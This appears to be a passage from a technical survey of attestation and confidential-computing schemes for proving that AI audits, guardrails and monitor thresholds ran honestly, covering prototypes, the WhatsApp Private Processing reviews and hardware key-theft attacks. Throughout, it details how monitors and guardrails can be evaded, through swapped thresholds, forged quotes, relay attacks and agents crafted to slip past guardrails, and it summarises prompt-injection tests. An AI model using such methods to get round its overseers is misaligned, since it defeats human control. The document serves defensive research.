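| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Dollars per 100,000 tokens | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. It cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core machine because AWS requires a larger machine to host it. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices imply about 48 times, and the lower figure matches the ordinary four-core machine. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost about five times as much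 as ordinary inference.

The protocol is meant to assure users that a model is "compliant", but it produces only a score, R, and does not specify what score a model needs to be compliant. The auditor could write a pass mark into the audit code, where the existing hash would cover it. Without one, an operator can publish a score of 51.4% and claim afterwards that the pass mark was always 50%.

The first three columns come from the same compressed model and differ slightly because of random sampling. With a pass mark of 50%, that model would pass twice and fail once, so an operator who could repeat the audit and publish only the best run would not need to move the threshold. The measured accuracy also depends on how the auditor treats unreadable answers. The enclave's accuracy is 51.4% if they count as wrong and 57.4% if the auditor leaves them out. The hash of the audit code fixes that choice,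 but users see just the hash because the auditor shares the code only with the regulator.

The preparation step leaves another gap, because a developer may audit the compressed model and then deploy the original. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the original but not that their scores agree, and the table suggests that they may differ by several points. Schnabl and colleagues base their security argument on the protocol's design and did not simulate any attacks.

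### A guardrail on every answer

A benchmark taken before release doesn't show users that a safety filter is running today. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who advertises such a filter, or guardrail, but skips it or runs a weakened version. In their solution, an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as web search) attaches an attestation quote to its answer to prove that a particular open-source guardrail ran first.

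Every message and tool call passes through a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The TEE measures this program at launch. The developer then loads the agent, which stays private and unmeasured. For each answer r to a message x, the TEE issues a quote containing the launch measurement and H(x, r). Users can build the open-source wrapper themselves to find the expected launch measurement.

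Jin and colleagues tested this on AWS Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that used GPT-5.1 as its model. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. They then simulated three kinds of tampering:

| Tampering | Detected | How |
|---|---|---|
| One changed line in the guardrail's code | 10 of 10 | Wrong launch measurement |
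| One changed byte in the quote | 100 of 100 | Invalid signature |
| A changed answer | 100 of 100 | Wrong hash |

The team evidently assembled the software correctly, but the perfect scores are weak evidence that it would withstand determined attackers. A working hash or signature check catches a changed byte every time, so running the test a hundred times adds almost nothing to running it once.

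The launch measurement covers the guardrail's configuration, so it would also cover a numeric threshold stored there. Raising the threshold from, say, 0.70 to 0.85 should cause the same mismatch as changing a line of code, although Jin and colleagues did not test this. But a developer can publish a new version of the guardrail with the looser threshold, and its quotes will be valid. Users then have to know which version to trust. The team leaves that judgement to the research community, since few users will study a guardrail themselves.

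The extra time was moderate. A Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, a Loki check took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0, and generating an answer took 25% or 38% longer, depending on the dataset. Producing each quote took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The percentages are rough because times varied widely between requests (the slower set of answers averaged 2.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.7).

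The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that could run the same agent without a TEE. The enclave needs a larger machine because it must hold the whole guardrail program and its operating system in memory. The ratio is high because the small machine costs so little, and the difference is only about $130 a month.

A more serious limitation is that Llama Guard did not run inside the enclave. The wrapper sent each text to a commercial service that hosts the model. The quote therefore proves that the approved code sent the text to that service and acted on the reply, but it does not prove which weights produced the reply. If the service replaced Llama Guard with a more lenient model, the launch measurement would stay the same. Jin and colleagues say that verifiers must decide whether to trust outside services. A monitor small enough to run inside the enclave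 would avoid the problem.

Even the genuine Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. A developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent whose harmful answers get past it. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

They also ran a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, where an agent offered proofs with some of its answers. In that version, the signed data contained the answer but not the question, so a dishonest developer could display a genuine "no" beside a question the user never asked. The agent could also decide when to offer a proof. Users have to request one if they want it for a particular answer, and answers without proofs remain unverified.

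### A policy signed with the inputs it came from

Proof-of-Guardrail judges every answer with one fixed configuration, while *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses a new policy for each task. KNOX is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which authorities can observe an AI system before its release. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up such sandboxes but does not specify the technology. KNOX runs AI agents on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both in confidential mode.

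A planning model reads the user's request before the agent has seen any outside material that might contain malicious instructions, and lists the tool calls the task should need. KNOX turns this list into a policy. In the paper's example, the agent has to summarise a report and email it to an auditor. The policy permits one command and then one email to the auditor's address, with limits of eight turns and 64 megabytes per file. A program called the reference monitor checks every action the agent proposes against the policy and blocks any that do not match.

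The system signs the policy together with everything that went into it:

Sign(H(p, C, R, T, Γ))

Here p is the user's request, C lists the operating-system functions that each tool needs, R is the set of applicable regulations, T is the expected sequence of tool calls and Γ contains the rules, including the numeric limits. Suppose the monitor stopped the agent after eight turns, and the operator wants to claim that the limit was 20. Changing the limit would change Γ, so the signature would no longer match. Citing a different regulation to justify a laxer rule would change R and also invalidate the signature. If the signature did not cover the policy's inputs, the verifier could not tell whether the rules followed from the request or somebody had added an exception.

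Each decision then gets a signature of its own:

Sign(H(α, e, Γ_α, v, m))

In this record, α is the proposed action, e the expected one, Γ_α the rules that apply to α, v the verdict and m the hash of the log entry. The record is closer than any other prototype's to the signed record in the general protocol described earlier, because one signature covers the action, the rules and the verdict. When a language model decides whether an action complies with a regulation, the record also covers the model's weights, its instructions and the label it returned. KNOX chains all the records, and one hardware quote covers the whole run.

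*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a similar link for a monitor that looks for leaks of private data. The signed hash includes both the monitor model and the signed record of the output, so the operator cannot attach a favourable verdict to a different output or attribute the verdict to a different monitor.

KNOX's signatures do not show that the inputs were strict enough. An operator who sets a limit of 20 turns from the start gets an equally valid policy. The paper's definitions of the signed records also don't include a time or a verifier's nonce, so an operator could repeat a task with a higher limit and hand over only the second run. Registering each policy with an outside party before the run would prevent this.

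Duddu and colleagues adapted InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. They built 400 test cases covering 40 applications, such as Gmail and Slack, and replaced the real services with placeholder functions. They used three open models in turn as the agent.

| What the monitor checked | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
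|---|---|---|
| Privacy regulations, agent Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Privacy regulations, agent Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Privacy regulations, agent Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |
| Tool calls, all agents | 100% | 100% |
| System calls that pass through the monitor, all agents | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions, all agents | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores come from exact comparisons, such as comparing the hash of the proposed tool call with the hash of the expected one. The regulation check depends on the output of a language model, Qwen3.5-9B. With Gemma as the agent, it let through 18% of the forbidden disclosures, and those wrong verdicts carry signatures as valid as the others. The percentages also rest on few cases, since only 150 test cases concerned regulations and the team scored only those in which the agent disclosed the data.

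A compromised tool can also bypass the monitor by calling the operating system directly. In a separate set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of forbidden system calls. Adding operating-system filters, which KNOX sets up afresh for each task, raised this to 100%. But Duddu and colleagues concede that the hardware quote cannot prove that the system installed those filters. They suggest recording the filters in a runtime register, which is also one way to record a threshold that the software loads after launch.

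A hardware quote took 3 to 5 milliseconds, and a signature inside the TEE took about 0.1 milliseconds. Running all four checks together added at most 0.42% to the time a task took, and the highest overhead for any single check was 0.70%. These figures cover only signing the evidence. They exclude the time the judge model needs to reach a verdict, the initial hashing of the model's weights, and the slowdown from using a TEE, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

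The test attacks targeted the agent. Duddu and colleagues argue that nobody could alter a signed policy unnoticed, but they did not report trying to. They exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, which an operator often has. The next section describes how researchers have used such access to extract attestation keys.

They also suggest that regulators could use a numeric threshold, allowing an agent onto the market only if the monitor blocked less than a certain share of its actions. They do not propose a value, and the signed evidence has no place for one. This may be right, because the regulator should choose the limit. However, the share of blocked actions depends on the tasks and on how strict the policies are, so an operator could lower it by choosing easy tasks. The regulator would have to fix the tasks, the policy's inputs and the limit before the test begins.

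### Four cases on an emulated chip

Sokolov attacked the evidence itself in the small experiment described earlier. The experiment used a software emulator on a single workstation in place of a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that keeps hashes in registers and signs them on request. The test had four cases.

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected state and fresh nonce | Attested |
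| A different hash in the model's register | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The last case matters most for thresholds. If the operator changed a "bad" outcome to "good", the old quote would no longer match. But a TPM signs whatever data its caller supplies, so an operator who controlled the calling program could answer a fresh nonce with a new quote over the false outcome, and the registers would still hold the expected hashes. Sokolov did not test this attack. To prevent it, the measured software has to compute the outcome and be the only program able to request a signature for it, as in the designs that keep the signing key inside a TEE.

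Sokolov acknowledges several limits to the experiment. The verifier was a minimal substitute that did not check a manufacturer's certificates, and the agent's record was synthetic. Only "attested" and "contested" correspond, provisionally, to grades in the IETF's draft vocabulary. The experiment tested only one example of each failure, so it tested "expired" with a replayed quote but not, for example, with a lapsed certificate. The paper gives no running times, and other researchers must ask for the scripts and logs. The planned next step is a test on real hardware with a real model.

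### Signing a score and the data behind it

*PAL*M* used the same kinds of hardware as KNOX, and two of its authors also worked on KNOX. It signs statements about operations on a model, such as training, evaluation and inference. For an evaluation, the quote covers hashes of the model, the test data and the score, and the GPU provides separate evidence. Like *Attestable Audits*, it signs the score without a pass mark.

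Its contribution to calibration is a way to prove which data somebody used. A large dataset stays on disk, outside the TEE's protection, so the operator could alter it after the TEE had hashed it. *PAL*M* hashes each record at the moment the program reads it and multiplies the results:

MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record in position i, h turns it into a large number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't change the product, so the program may read the records in random order. Replacing a record or moving it to another position does change the product.

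The prototype can also sign the distribution of an attribute in a dataset. This would help with the drift monitor described earlier, whose operator made a bad hour look good by replacing the reference sample. A signed statement would tie the reference distribution to one sample, and a replacement would have a different hash. Hashing took about 2.5 milliseconds per record, so a reference sample of 10,000 requests would need about 25 seconds at each calibration. Hashing time matters more for huge collections. For the whole of BookCorpus, a large collection of books, the job took 577 minutes with the data on disk, compared with 332 minutes without hashing. With the data in protected memory, the hashing took three seconds.

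The inference times show that an operator should avoid rehashing the model's weights for every answer. Signing a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, because the prototype spent 27 seconds hashing the inputs and outputs, mainly the 15 gigabytes of weights. Over a session of 50 prompts, the same work raised the total from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%. KNOX avoids the repeated delay by hashing its weights once, at startup. A calibration artefact is only a hundred bytes or so, so adding its hash to every signed record would take almost no time, and speed does not justify leaving the threshold out.

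The team also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The analysis confirmed that an attacker who controls the network and the host software cannot forge a quote or replay an old one. The proof assumes that the hardware works as designed, and it does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through timing or memory patterns. It also does not address whether a score was good enough.

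### How the prototypes compare

| Prototype | Hardware | What the evidence covers | Attacks tried | Measured cost | Where a numeric limit would go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and colleagues | AWS Nitro, no GPU | Model, audit code and data, score (missing from the pseudo-code) | None | 2.2 times an ordinary processor, about 48 times a GPU | In the audit code, but there is none |
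| Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues | AWS Nitro, models outside | Guardrail code and configuration, message, answer | Changed code, quote and answer, all caught | 25% to 38% more time, 18.5 times the hourly price | In the configuration |
| KNOX, by Duddu and colleagues | Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100 | Policy and its inputs, each action and verdict, models | Prompt injection, forbidden disclosures and system calls, mostly blocked | Under 1%, without the judge's own time | In the policy, as with the limit of eight turns |
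| *PAL*M* | Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100 | Model, data, score | None on the prototype, but a formal proof of the protocol | 13% more time for a session of 50 prompts | Nowhere |
| Emulated TPM, by Sokolov | None, software only | Machine state, stand-in for the model, outcome | Changed model hash, replay, forged outcome, all caught | Not reported | Nowhere |

The overheads are not directly comparable. The figure of 48 compares a slow processor with a fast GPU, 18.5 compares the rents of two machines, and the figures for KNOX and *PAL*M* use a model already running in a TEE as the baseline. An operator with confidential GPUs can expect roughly the KNOX figure for signing. Other operators must add the overhead of the TEE itself, and these experiments do not show how large that would be for a large commercial model, since the largest model run in any of the TEEs had 14 billion parameters.

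### The test that is missing

None of the five experiments tested an attack in which someone collects readings, then changes a numeric threshold and presents the new verdicts as the original ones. The changed line in Proof-of-Guardrail altered the check before it ran, and the forged outcome on the emulated TPM altered a verdict without changing the rule behind it.

Alimoğlu came closer while testing the blockchain program described earlier. Alimoğlu registered a claim about one run of an AI pipeline, then submitted a conflicting claim about the same run with a higher sequence number, which the program refused. Each claim contains a hash of the threshold, so the program should also refuse a second claim with a laxer threshold. In another test, however, an operator who was temporarily offline signed two competing versions and disclosed only one, and the ledger showed no sign of the other. An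 operator could therefore sign one version with a threshold of 0.70 and another with 0.85, then wait to see which it preferred.

Two zero-knowledge designs also address changes to the settings. *ZK-SenseLM* guards against a device that applies an unregistered threshold, which is a different threat from an operator who re-judges old readings.

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), the hash that every audit proof refers to covers the calibration data, so any recalibration invalidates all earlier proofs. That is sensible for proofs about the current system, but an operator with three bad hours in a monitor's history could recalibrate and declare the proofs of those hours void. Verifiers should therefore keep accepting the old hash for the period in which it applied.

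A proper experiment would need an operator team, a verifier team and organisers who know the truth. The organisers would run a small monitor inside a TEE and register its artefact, including the limit of 0.70, with an outside party. They would then send it 1,000 requests, with perhaps 200 scoring between 0.70 and 0.85, so that the choice of limit affects many verdicts. A few scores should lie almost exactly on the limit because, according to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, converting a model for zero-knowledge proofs can shift its numbers by up to 0.1%, enough to move a score of 0.7003 below 0.70.

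The operator team would see all the readings and have administrator rights, but could not attack the hardware. In half the trials, the organisers would ask the team to make the bad period look good by any means. It could replace the threshold, restore an older artefact, change the scaling or the reference sample, backdate a registration, or shorten the requests before they reach the monitor. In the other half, the team would behave honestly, so that a verifier could not get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Some of these honest trials would include a recalibration that the team had announced and justified beforehand.

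The verifiers would receive only what a relying party would have. Some would get the signed readings alone, some would also get records containing the artefact's hash, and some would get the outside party's dates as well. They would report the verdict for each period, whether anyone had changed the rules and, if so, when. The organisers could then count how many deceptions the verifiers caught with each set of evidence, and how many honest operators they wrongly accused.

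In theory, verifiers with only the readings should do no better than chance at spotting replaced thresholds, and those with hashes and dates should catch nearly all of them. All three groups would probably miss shortened requests. A fourth group could test a remedy that Bicakci proposes for grant applications, which is to record one hash of each document as it arrived and another of the cleaned-up text that the model reads.

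The number of different attacks matters more than the number of repetitions. If attacks varied at random, catching 10 out of 10 would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Attacks from several independent operator teams would be a better test than one team repeating the same edit a hundred times.

The organisers should also publish their scoring rules in advance. Alimoğlu admits that the threshold and the number of reruns were not fixed beforehand. In an earlier version of that study, Alimoğlu, with no intent to deceive, chose the threshold on the same answers used for scoring, and a limit of 0.359 appeared to separate honest from false answers perfectly. Using separate calibration questions and a fixed system prompt gave the limit of 0.608 mentioned earlier, and both kinds of error appeared.

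In another useful precaution, *OVIG* has auditors choose at random which parts of a training run to check, and only after the provider has committed to its records. It assumes that whoever sets the boundary does so honestly. This experiment should drop that assumption for the operator.

The work is affordable. At the hourly price that Jin and colleagues paid, a week on their machine would cost about $32, plus fees for any outside models. The main cost would be paying the two teams.

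## Security tests: unmeasured configuration, stolen keys and redirected connections

The prototypes' designers attacked their own small systems and mostly left attackers with physical access out of scope. Outside testers have examined a much larger system, WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries on Meta's servers. It uses TEEs to keep messages private from Meta rather than to protect the integrity of monitoring thresholds, but it must defend against the adversary considered here, an operator's own staff with administrator rights and access to the hardware.

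*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a review that Meta commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and to running machines, and published the results that August. They found 28 issues, eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four. The other eight were low or informational in severity.

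Meta only partly fixed two of the high-severity issues, and both affect what an outsider can check. Outsiders could not rebuild the software images from source, and a valid attestation quote did not show that the machine belonged to Meta.

### Configuration outside the launch measurement

When one of these virtual machines started, it read a disk image supplied by the host computer. The image contained settings, certificates and proofs that Meta had logged its software. The launch measurement did not cover the image, and the software did not validate it. One file in the image set environment variables, named values that a program reads as it starts. Hess and colleagues found that a Meta engineer with access to the host could use such a variable to run a hostile program inside the TEE. The quote would still be valid, so users' phones would still connect.

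The reviewers found a similar gap in the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. The host supplied these tables, and the launch measurement did not cover them either. In a test, they wrote a table that changed the virtual machine's memory during startup.

An operator could loosen a threshold stored on that disk image without running a hostile program. If the operator raised it from 0.70 to 0.85 and restarted the system, the quote would contain the same launch measurement as before.

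Meta added a hash of the expected hardware table to the launch measurement, so a changed table now produces a different quote. For the environment variables, it allowed only a fixed set of names and limited each value to at most 50 characters, which can be letters, digits, dots, dashes or underscores. That keeps out hostile programs, but it would not protect a threshold, because both "0.70" and "0.85" pass the check. To protect a threshold, its hash must be in the launch measurement or, as described earlier, in each signed record.

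Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) advises developers either to measure every piece of data a TEE loads or to treat it as potentially hostile. Only measuring works for a threshold, because the monitor has to apply whatever limit it is given.

Meta also has files that it measures but does not publish, such as model weights and prompts. It enters their hashes in a public log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the TEE checks each file against the log before use. Hess and colleagues found three faults in this arrangement that would also affect a threshold file:

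- The check could fail without consequence. When the reviewers altered a file, the checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed this.
- The software did not check which log a proof came from. An engineer could therefore have registered a hostile image in a test log that nobody watched. Meta fixed this too, by restricting clients to a set of trusted logs.
- The hash of a directory covered the contents of its files, in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names. Suppose the file `threshold_live` contains 0.70 and `threshold_test` contains 0.85. If the operator renames the first `archive` and the second `threshold_live`, the hash stays the same but the live limit becomes 0.85.

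Meta had not fixed the third fault when the review ended. It replied that its private files contain no unmeasured code, which answers the reviewers' concern about hostile code but would not rule out an unmeasured threshold. The reviewers rated this fault and the failed check as low severity because they were assessing message privacy, but both would be serious in a system meant to hold an operator to its threshold.

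Trail of Bits says that negative testing (deliberately supplying bad inputs) could have caught many of the 28 issues. A simple negative test for a monitor could load an unregistered artefact and confirm that the monitor does not start.

### Old quotes, false patch levels and images nobody could rebuild

The quotes originally contained no nonce from the user's phone. Anyone who broke into one TEE and copied its connection key could therefore have impersonated the service indefinitely on ordinary hardware. Meta now includes a random value from each new connection in the quote.

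The phones also accepted the firmware's own report of its patch level. AMD's certificate for the attestation key states the patch level too, and compromised firmware cannot alter the certificate, but the phones did not compare the two. Old firmware with a known flaw could therefore have reported a current patch level. Meta has since added the comparison. Any verifier, not only WhatsApp's, can check a quote's signature correctly and still accept a false statement inside it.

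In another high-severity issue, the software switched on confidential mode in the graphics processors that run the language models but never checked their attestation. A device imitating an NVIDIA processor would therefore have been accepted. Meta also added this check.

The images were harder to deal with. Meta planned to publish them as binary files, but researchers could not build the same files from public source code. Hess and colleagues warn that changing a single instruction in one program could create a back door. At the time of the review, one developer could have made such a change without a colleague's approval, and the log would have recorded the altered image as genuine. Meta has since automated its builds and tightened its internal controls. These changes help Meta trust its own images, but outsiders still could not reproduce them when the review ended.

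The same difficulty would arise with a monitor. An auditor given only its binary can confirm the hash, but would struggle to confirm that the program compares each score with the registered threshold and does nothing else.

### The second review and the current ledger

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate review that NCC Group, another security firm, carried out over 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. The review produced 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, had not yet fixed one and accepted the risk of the other four.

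Both firms found that an attacker could keep using an old image with known flaws, because the log's proofs never expired. NCC Group also found that the host could attach extra network connections to a virtual machine and leak private data through them. Trail of Bits did not report this problem. Two expert teams examined the same system in the same months and found partly different problems, so a third would probably have found more.

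NCC Group also notes that the log holds only hashes of prompts, so outsiders can see that Meta changed a prompt but not what it now says. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into anything that is not open source. Full verification would require open code and reproducible builds for every logged item.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated 20 October 2026) describes the current system. Models and system prompts remain private. Meta gives eligible researchers access to its programs, its lists of withdrawn items and the identities of its approved machines, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days for security fixes.

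One of the logs is for "thresholds for integrity checks", and it is the closest thing to a registered calibration artefact in any deployed system described here. The white paper does not define these checks, but they may resemble those of Output Guard, a model that tests whether summaries comply with Meta's standards. The hash of the thresholds goes to an outside company, which dates and signs it, and the TEE's attestation includes proofs for the files that the TEE loads. Users can also export a report from the app that lists hashes of shared files loaded into the TEE. A user who kept these reports could probably show when the thresholds had changed.

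The reports contain only hashes, so an auditor could not tell from them whether a limit had risen or fallen. The white paper also describes no signed readings or verdicts, so the auditor would have no old verdicts to check against the old thresholds. Meta has a good reason to leave out readings and verdicts, since it designed the system so that it could not infer what any classifier had concluded about a user's messages.

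Meta limits the reuse of old files by making them expire, within weeks for system images and months for models, and by publishing a list of withdrawn files every three hours. The TEE now gets the time from an authenticated network source when it starts, then follows a counter that the host cannot alter. An operator that restored an old, lax threshold could therefore use it only until it expired or appeared on the list. But an operator that controls the list can leave the lax file off it.

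The log is still weak. Hess and colleagues recommended a Merkle tree because Cloudflare signs each entry separately, without linking it to the one before, so Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite the history. According to the white paper, the log still does not use one, so readers cannot obtain the short consistency proofs described earlier. Meta replied that cheating would require two separate companies to collude, which is some protection, although Meta chose Cloudflare as a supplier.

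### Attestation keys read from memory

Trail of Bits did not attempt physical attacks. NCC Group considered them a lesser concern because they would need physical access, special tools, expert knowledge and time. By the end of October 2025, three published attacks had suggested that these tools could be cheap.

Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a computer's memory and its processor. The memory holds only encrypted data, but the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. In WireTap and TEE.fail, an observer uses these repetitions to work out secrets. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the cost of the interposers for Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000.

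| Attack | Researchers | Affected platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Servers with DDR4 memory, including Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon | Defeated memory protection and attestation |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Recovered an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix | Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Recovered keys on both makers' platforms, in some cases attestation keys |

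The WireTap researchers obtained the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Intel's own checks classed the machine the key came from as fully trusted, and Keysight notes that quotes forged with the key are indistinguishable from real ones.

TEE.fail extended the method to current servers. Its researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), took attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status". They then used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without TEE protection. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system kernel. An intruder would have to gain that control, but the machine's operator already has it.

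AMD's attestation keys had leaked earlier by another route. Hess and colleagues cite a cheap attack that briefly disturbs the voltage of the security processor in two older generations of AMD's server chips. On the newer generation, the attack yields attestation keys for any firmware version, including future ones, so a firmware update does not help. Some of these keys are freely available online. At the time of the review, AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for the affected chips.

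Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms which processors the memory weakness affects. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. The chip makers' security promises largely exclude physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA could do little about stolen processor keys by itself, because its graphics processors depend on the main processor's TEE.

### Why a stolen key matters more here

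Someone who rents a cloud server can often accept this gap, because the cloud company guards its building, gains little from reading one customer's data and would lose business if caught. When AI inference is being monitored, the party under suspicion may own the building. It can take a server out of service for as long as it likes, and its attack needs to succeed on only one server.

An operator with a stolen attestation key no longer needs to change the threshold. It can generate a signing key on an ordinary computer, forge a quote stating that the approved monitor holds that key, and sign any readings it wants. It can then report the reading of 0.83 as 0.63, which is within the original limit of 0.70. Every hash matches, including that of the calibration artefact.

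Nonces do not protect old records from this. A genuine TEE would not put last Monday's nonce into a record made today, but an operator with a stolen key can, because it has known that nonce since Monday. A verifier that saved Monday's quote would notice that the signing key had changed, but an auditor who arrives a week later with no earlier quote to compare would not.

Sending hourly log heads to outside witnesses gives better protection, because the key theft would then affect only records that no earlier head covered. This is a strong reason to send them even when every record carries a hardware-backed signature.

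An operator that rents its machines from an independent cloud company has no physical access to them, so it would need that company's help to attack them. It could still buy its own server, extract that server's key and use it to forge quotes, which would be accepted unless the verifier knows which machines to accept.

### Connections that end at another machine

A valid quote is also of little use if the user's data goes to a different machine. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this. It combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, so a client can check the TEE while setting up the connection.

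Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several collaborators have found two kinds of attack on attested TLS. In a diversion attack, a connection meant for a legitimate server goes to a compromised one. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, credits this finding to joint work with two colleagues. In a relay attack, the attacker's machine passes the client's challenge to a genuine TEE and returns the TEE's quote, and the client then sends its data to the attacker. A nonce alone does not prevent this because the quote is real and fresh.

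The relay work drew wide attention in July 2026. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, describe tests of seven ways to bind a quote to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on keys. The seven were:

1. a random value from the client's TLS message
2. a separate random value for the attestation
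3. a value derived from the handshake's early secrets
4. the server's public key
5. items 2 and 3 together
6. items 2 and 4 together
7. items 2, 3 and 4 together

The researchers used ProVerif, a protocol checker similar to Tamarin. None of the seven reliably tied the quote to the keys that later encrypt the user's data. A major European security conference accepted the paper, and other IETF participants reproduced the results.

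If the quote contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) says that this binding gives no protection if the private key has leaked or if anyone outside the TEE holds it. Meta's software creates a new key pair for each connection request, so an attacker would have to obtain the private key quickly. That is difficult, but Sardar and colleagues mention a fault that could cause some AMD processors to return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. If software used those numbers to generate its keys, an attacker might be able to guess the keys.

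Their September draft records these responses:

| Product | Response by early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published a high-severity advisory in March and two critical ones in August |
| Test implementation of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived in July |
| Privasys | Published advisories, then moved attestation to after the handshake |
| Contrast, by Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July, but still vulnerable according to the researchers |
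| Meta's Private Processing | No reply listed, and still vulnerable according to the researchers |

The draft counts 14 published advisories and catalogue entries, but these cover fewer than 14 separate flaws. Three describe the same Cocos AI flaw, and several others describe one Privasys flaw in different pieces of software.

Meta's October white paper still describes a quote that contains a random value from the client and a hash of the server's public key. The paper correctly presents the random value as a defence against replaying old quotes, but a relay uses a new one. Adding that value, as Trail of Bits had recommended in 2025, closed a different gap that the firm had found. In 2026 the firm recommended tying attestation to a value derived from the whole handshake. Sardar and colleagues similarly want attestation moved to after the handshake, when the two ends share a secret that a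 relay would not know.

Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the research found a flaw in how the protocol binds a quote to a connection, not in the hardware. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the argument is sound because new software can repair the protocol.

A redirected user might check a quote from a machine whose limit is 0.70, but then talk to a copy of the model on another machine that has no monitor. A signed receipt with every answer, as in AIR, would help because the user could check it against the key in the quote, and the unmonitored machine could not produce the signature. The TEE should use separate keys for its connections and its records, so that a leaked connection key does not also allow forged records.

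### What can be repaired, and how

Trail of Bits describes the WhatsApp findings as gaps in implementation, not fundamental flaws in TEEs. That description fits the configuration files, patch levels and missing nonces, which Meta fixed in software. The relay attacks exploit a flaw in protocol design, which software can also fix. But the hardware was never designed to withstand interposer attacks, so until the chips change, the remaining defences depend on knowing where the machines are and who has physical access to them.

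One defence is a list of approved machines. Each AMD chip has an identity that appears in its certificate, and Meta now logs the certificates of the chips it uses. If verifiers enforce such a list, keys found online or taken from a second-hand server become useless. NCC Group assumed such a list when it judged hardware attacks infeasible. But the list does not protect against keys extracted from chips on it. Meta accepts a chip's identity when it first enrols the machine and watches for later changes, so a chip whose key someone had already extracted would pass. If the operator is the suspect, somebody else must compile the list.

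Supervised premises protect the listed machines. Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures, numbered tamper-evident seals and switches that cut the power when someone opens the case. The machine's certificate key would exist only in memory, so opening the case would erase it. They also suggest certificates that last an hour for connections and a day for machines, which would limit how long anything stolen could be used. They would let Meta's security staff apply the seals, with outside reviewers involved. If a monitor's operator is under suspicion, the outside reviewers should hold the seal numbers and make unannounced visits. This would be expensive for a whole data centre, but a small monitor may need only a few machines.

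A verifier could also require keys from more than one chip maker. TEE.fail shows that this does not help if one maker's evidence depends on the other's, as NVIDIA's did on the main processor's. Two machines, such as one with an Intel processor and one with an AMD processor, would have to compute the verdict independently, and the verifier would accept only matching results. If both machines were in the operator's building, attacking the second might cost only about another thousand dollars. If an auditor kept one of them, the operator could not reach its key, and the auditor's copy of the monitor would expose any false reading if it received the same requests.

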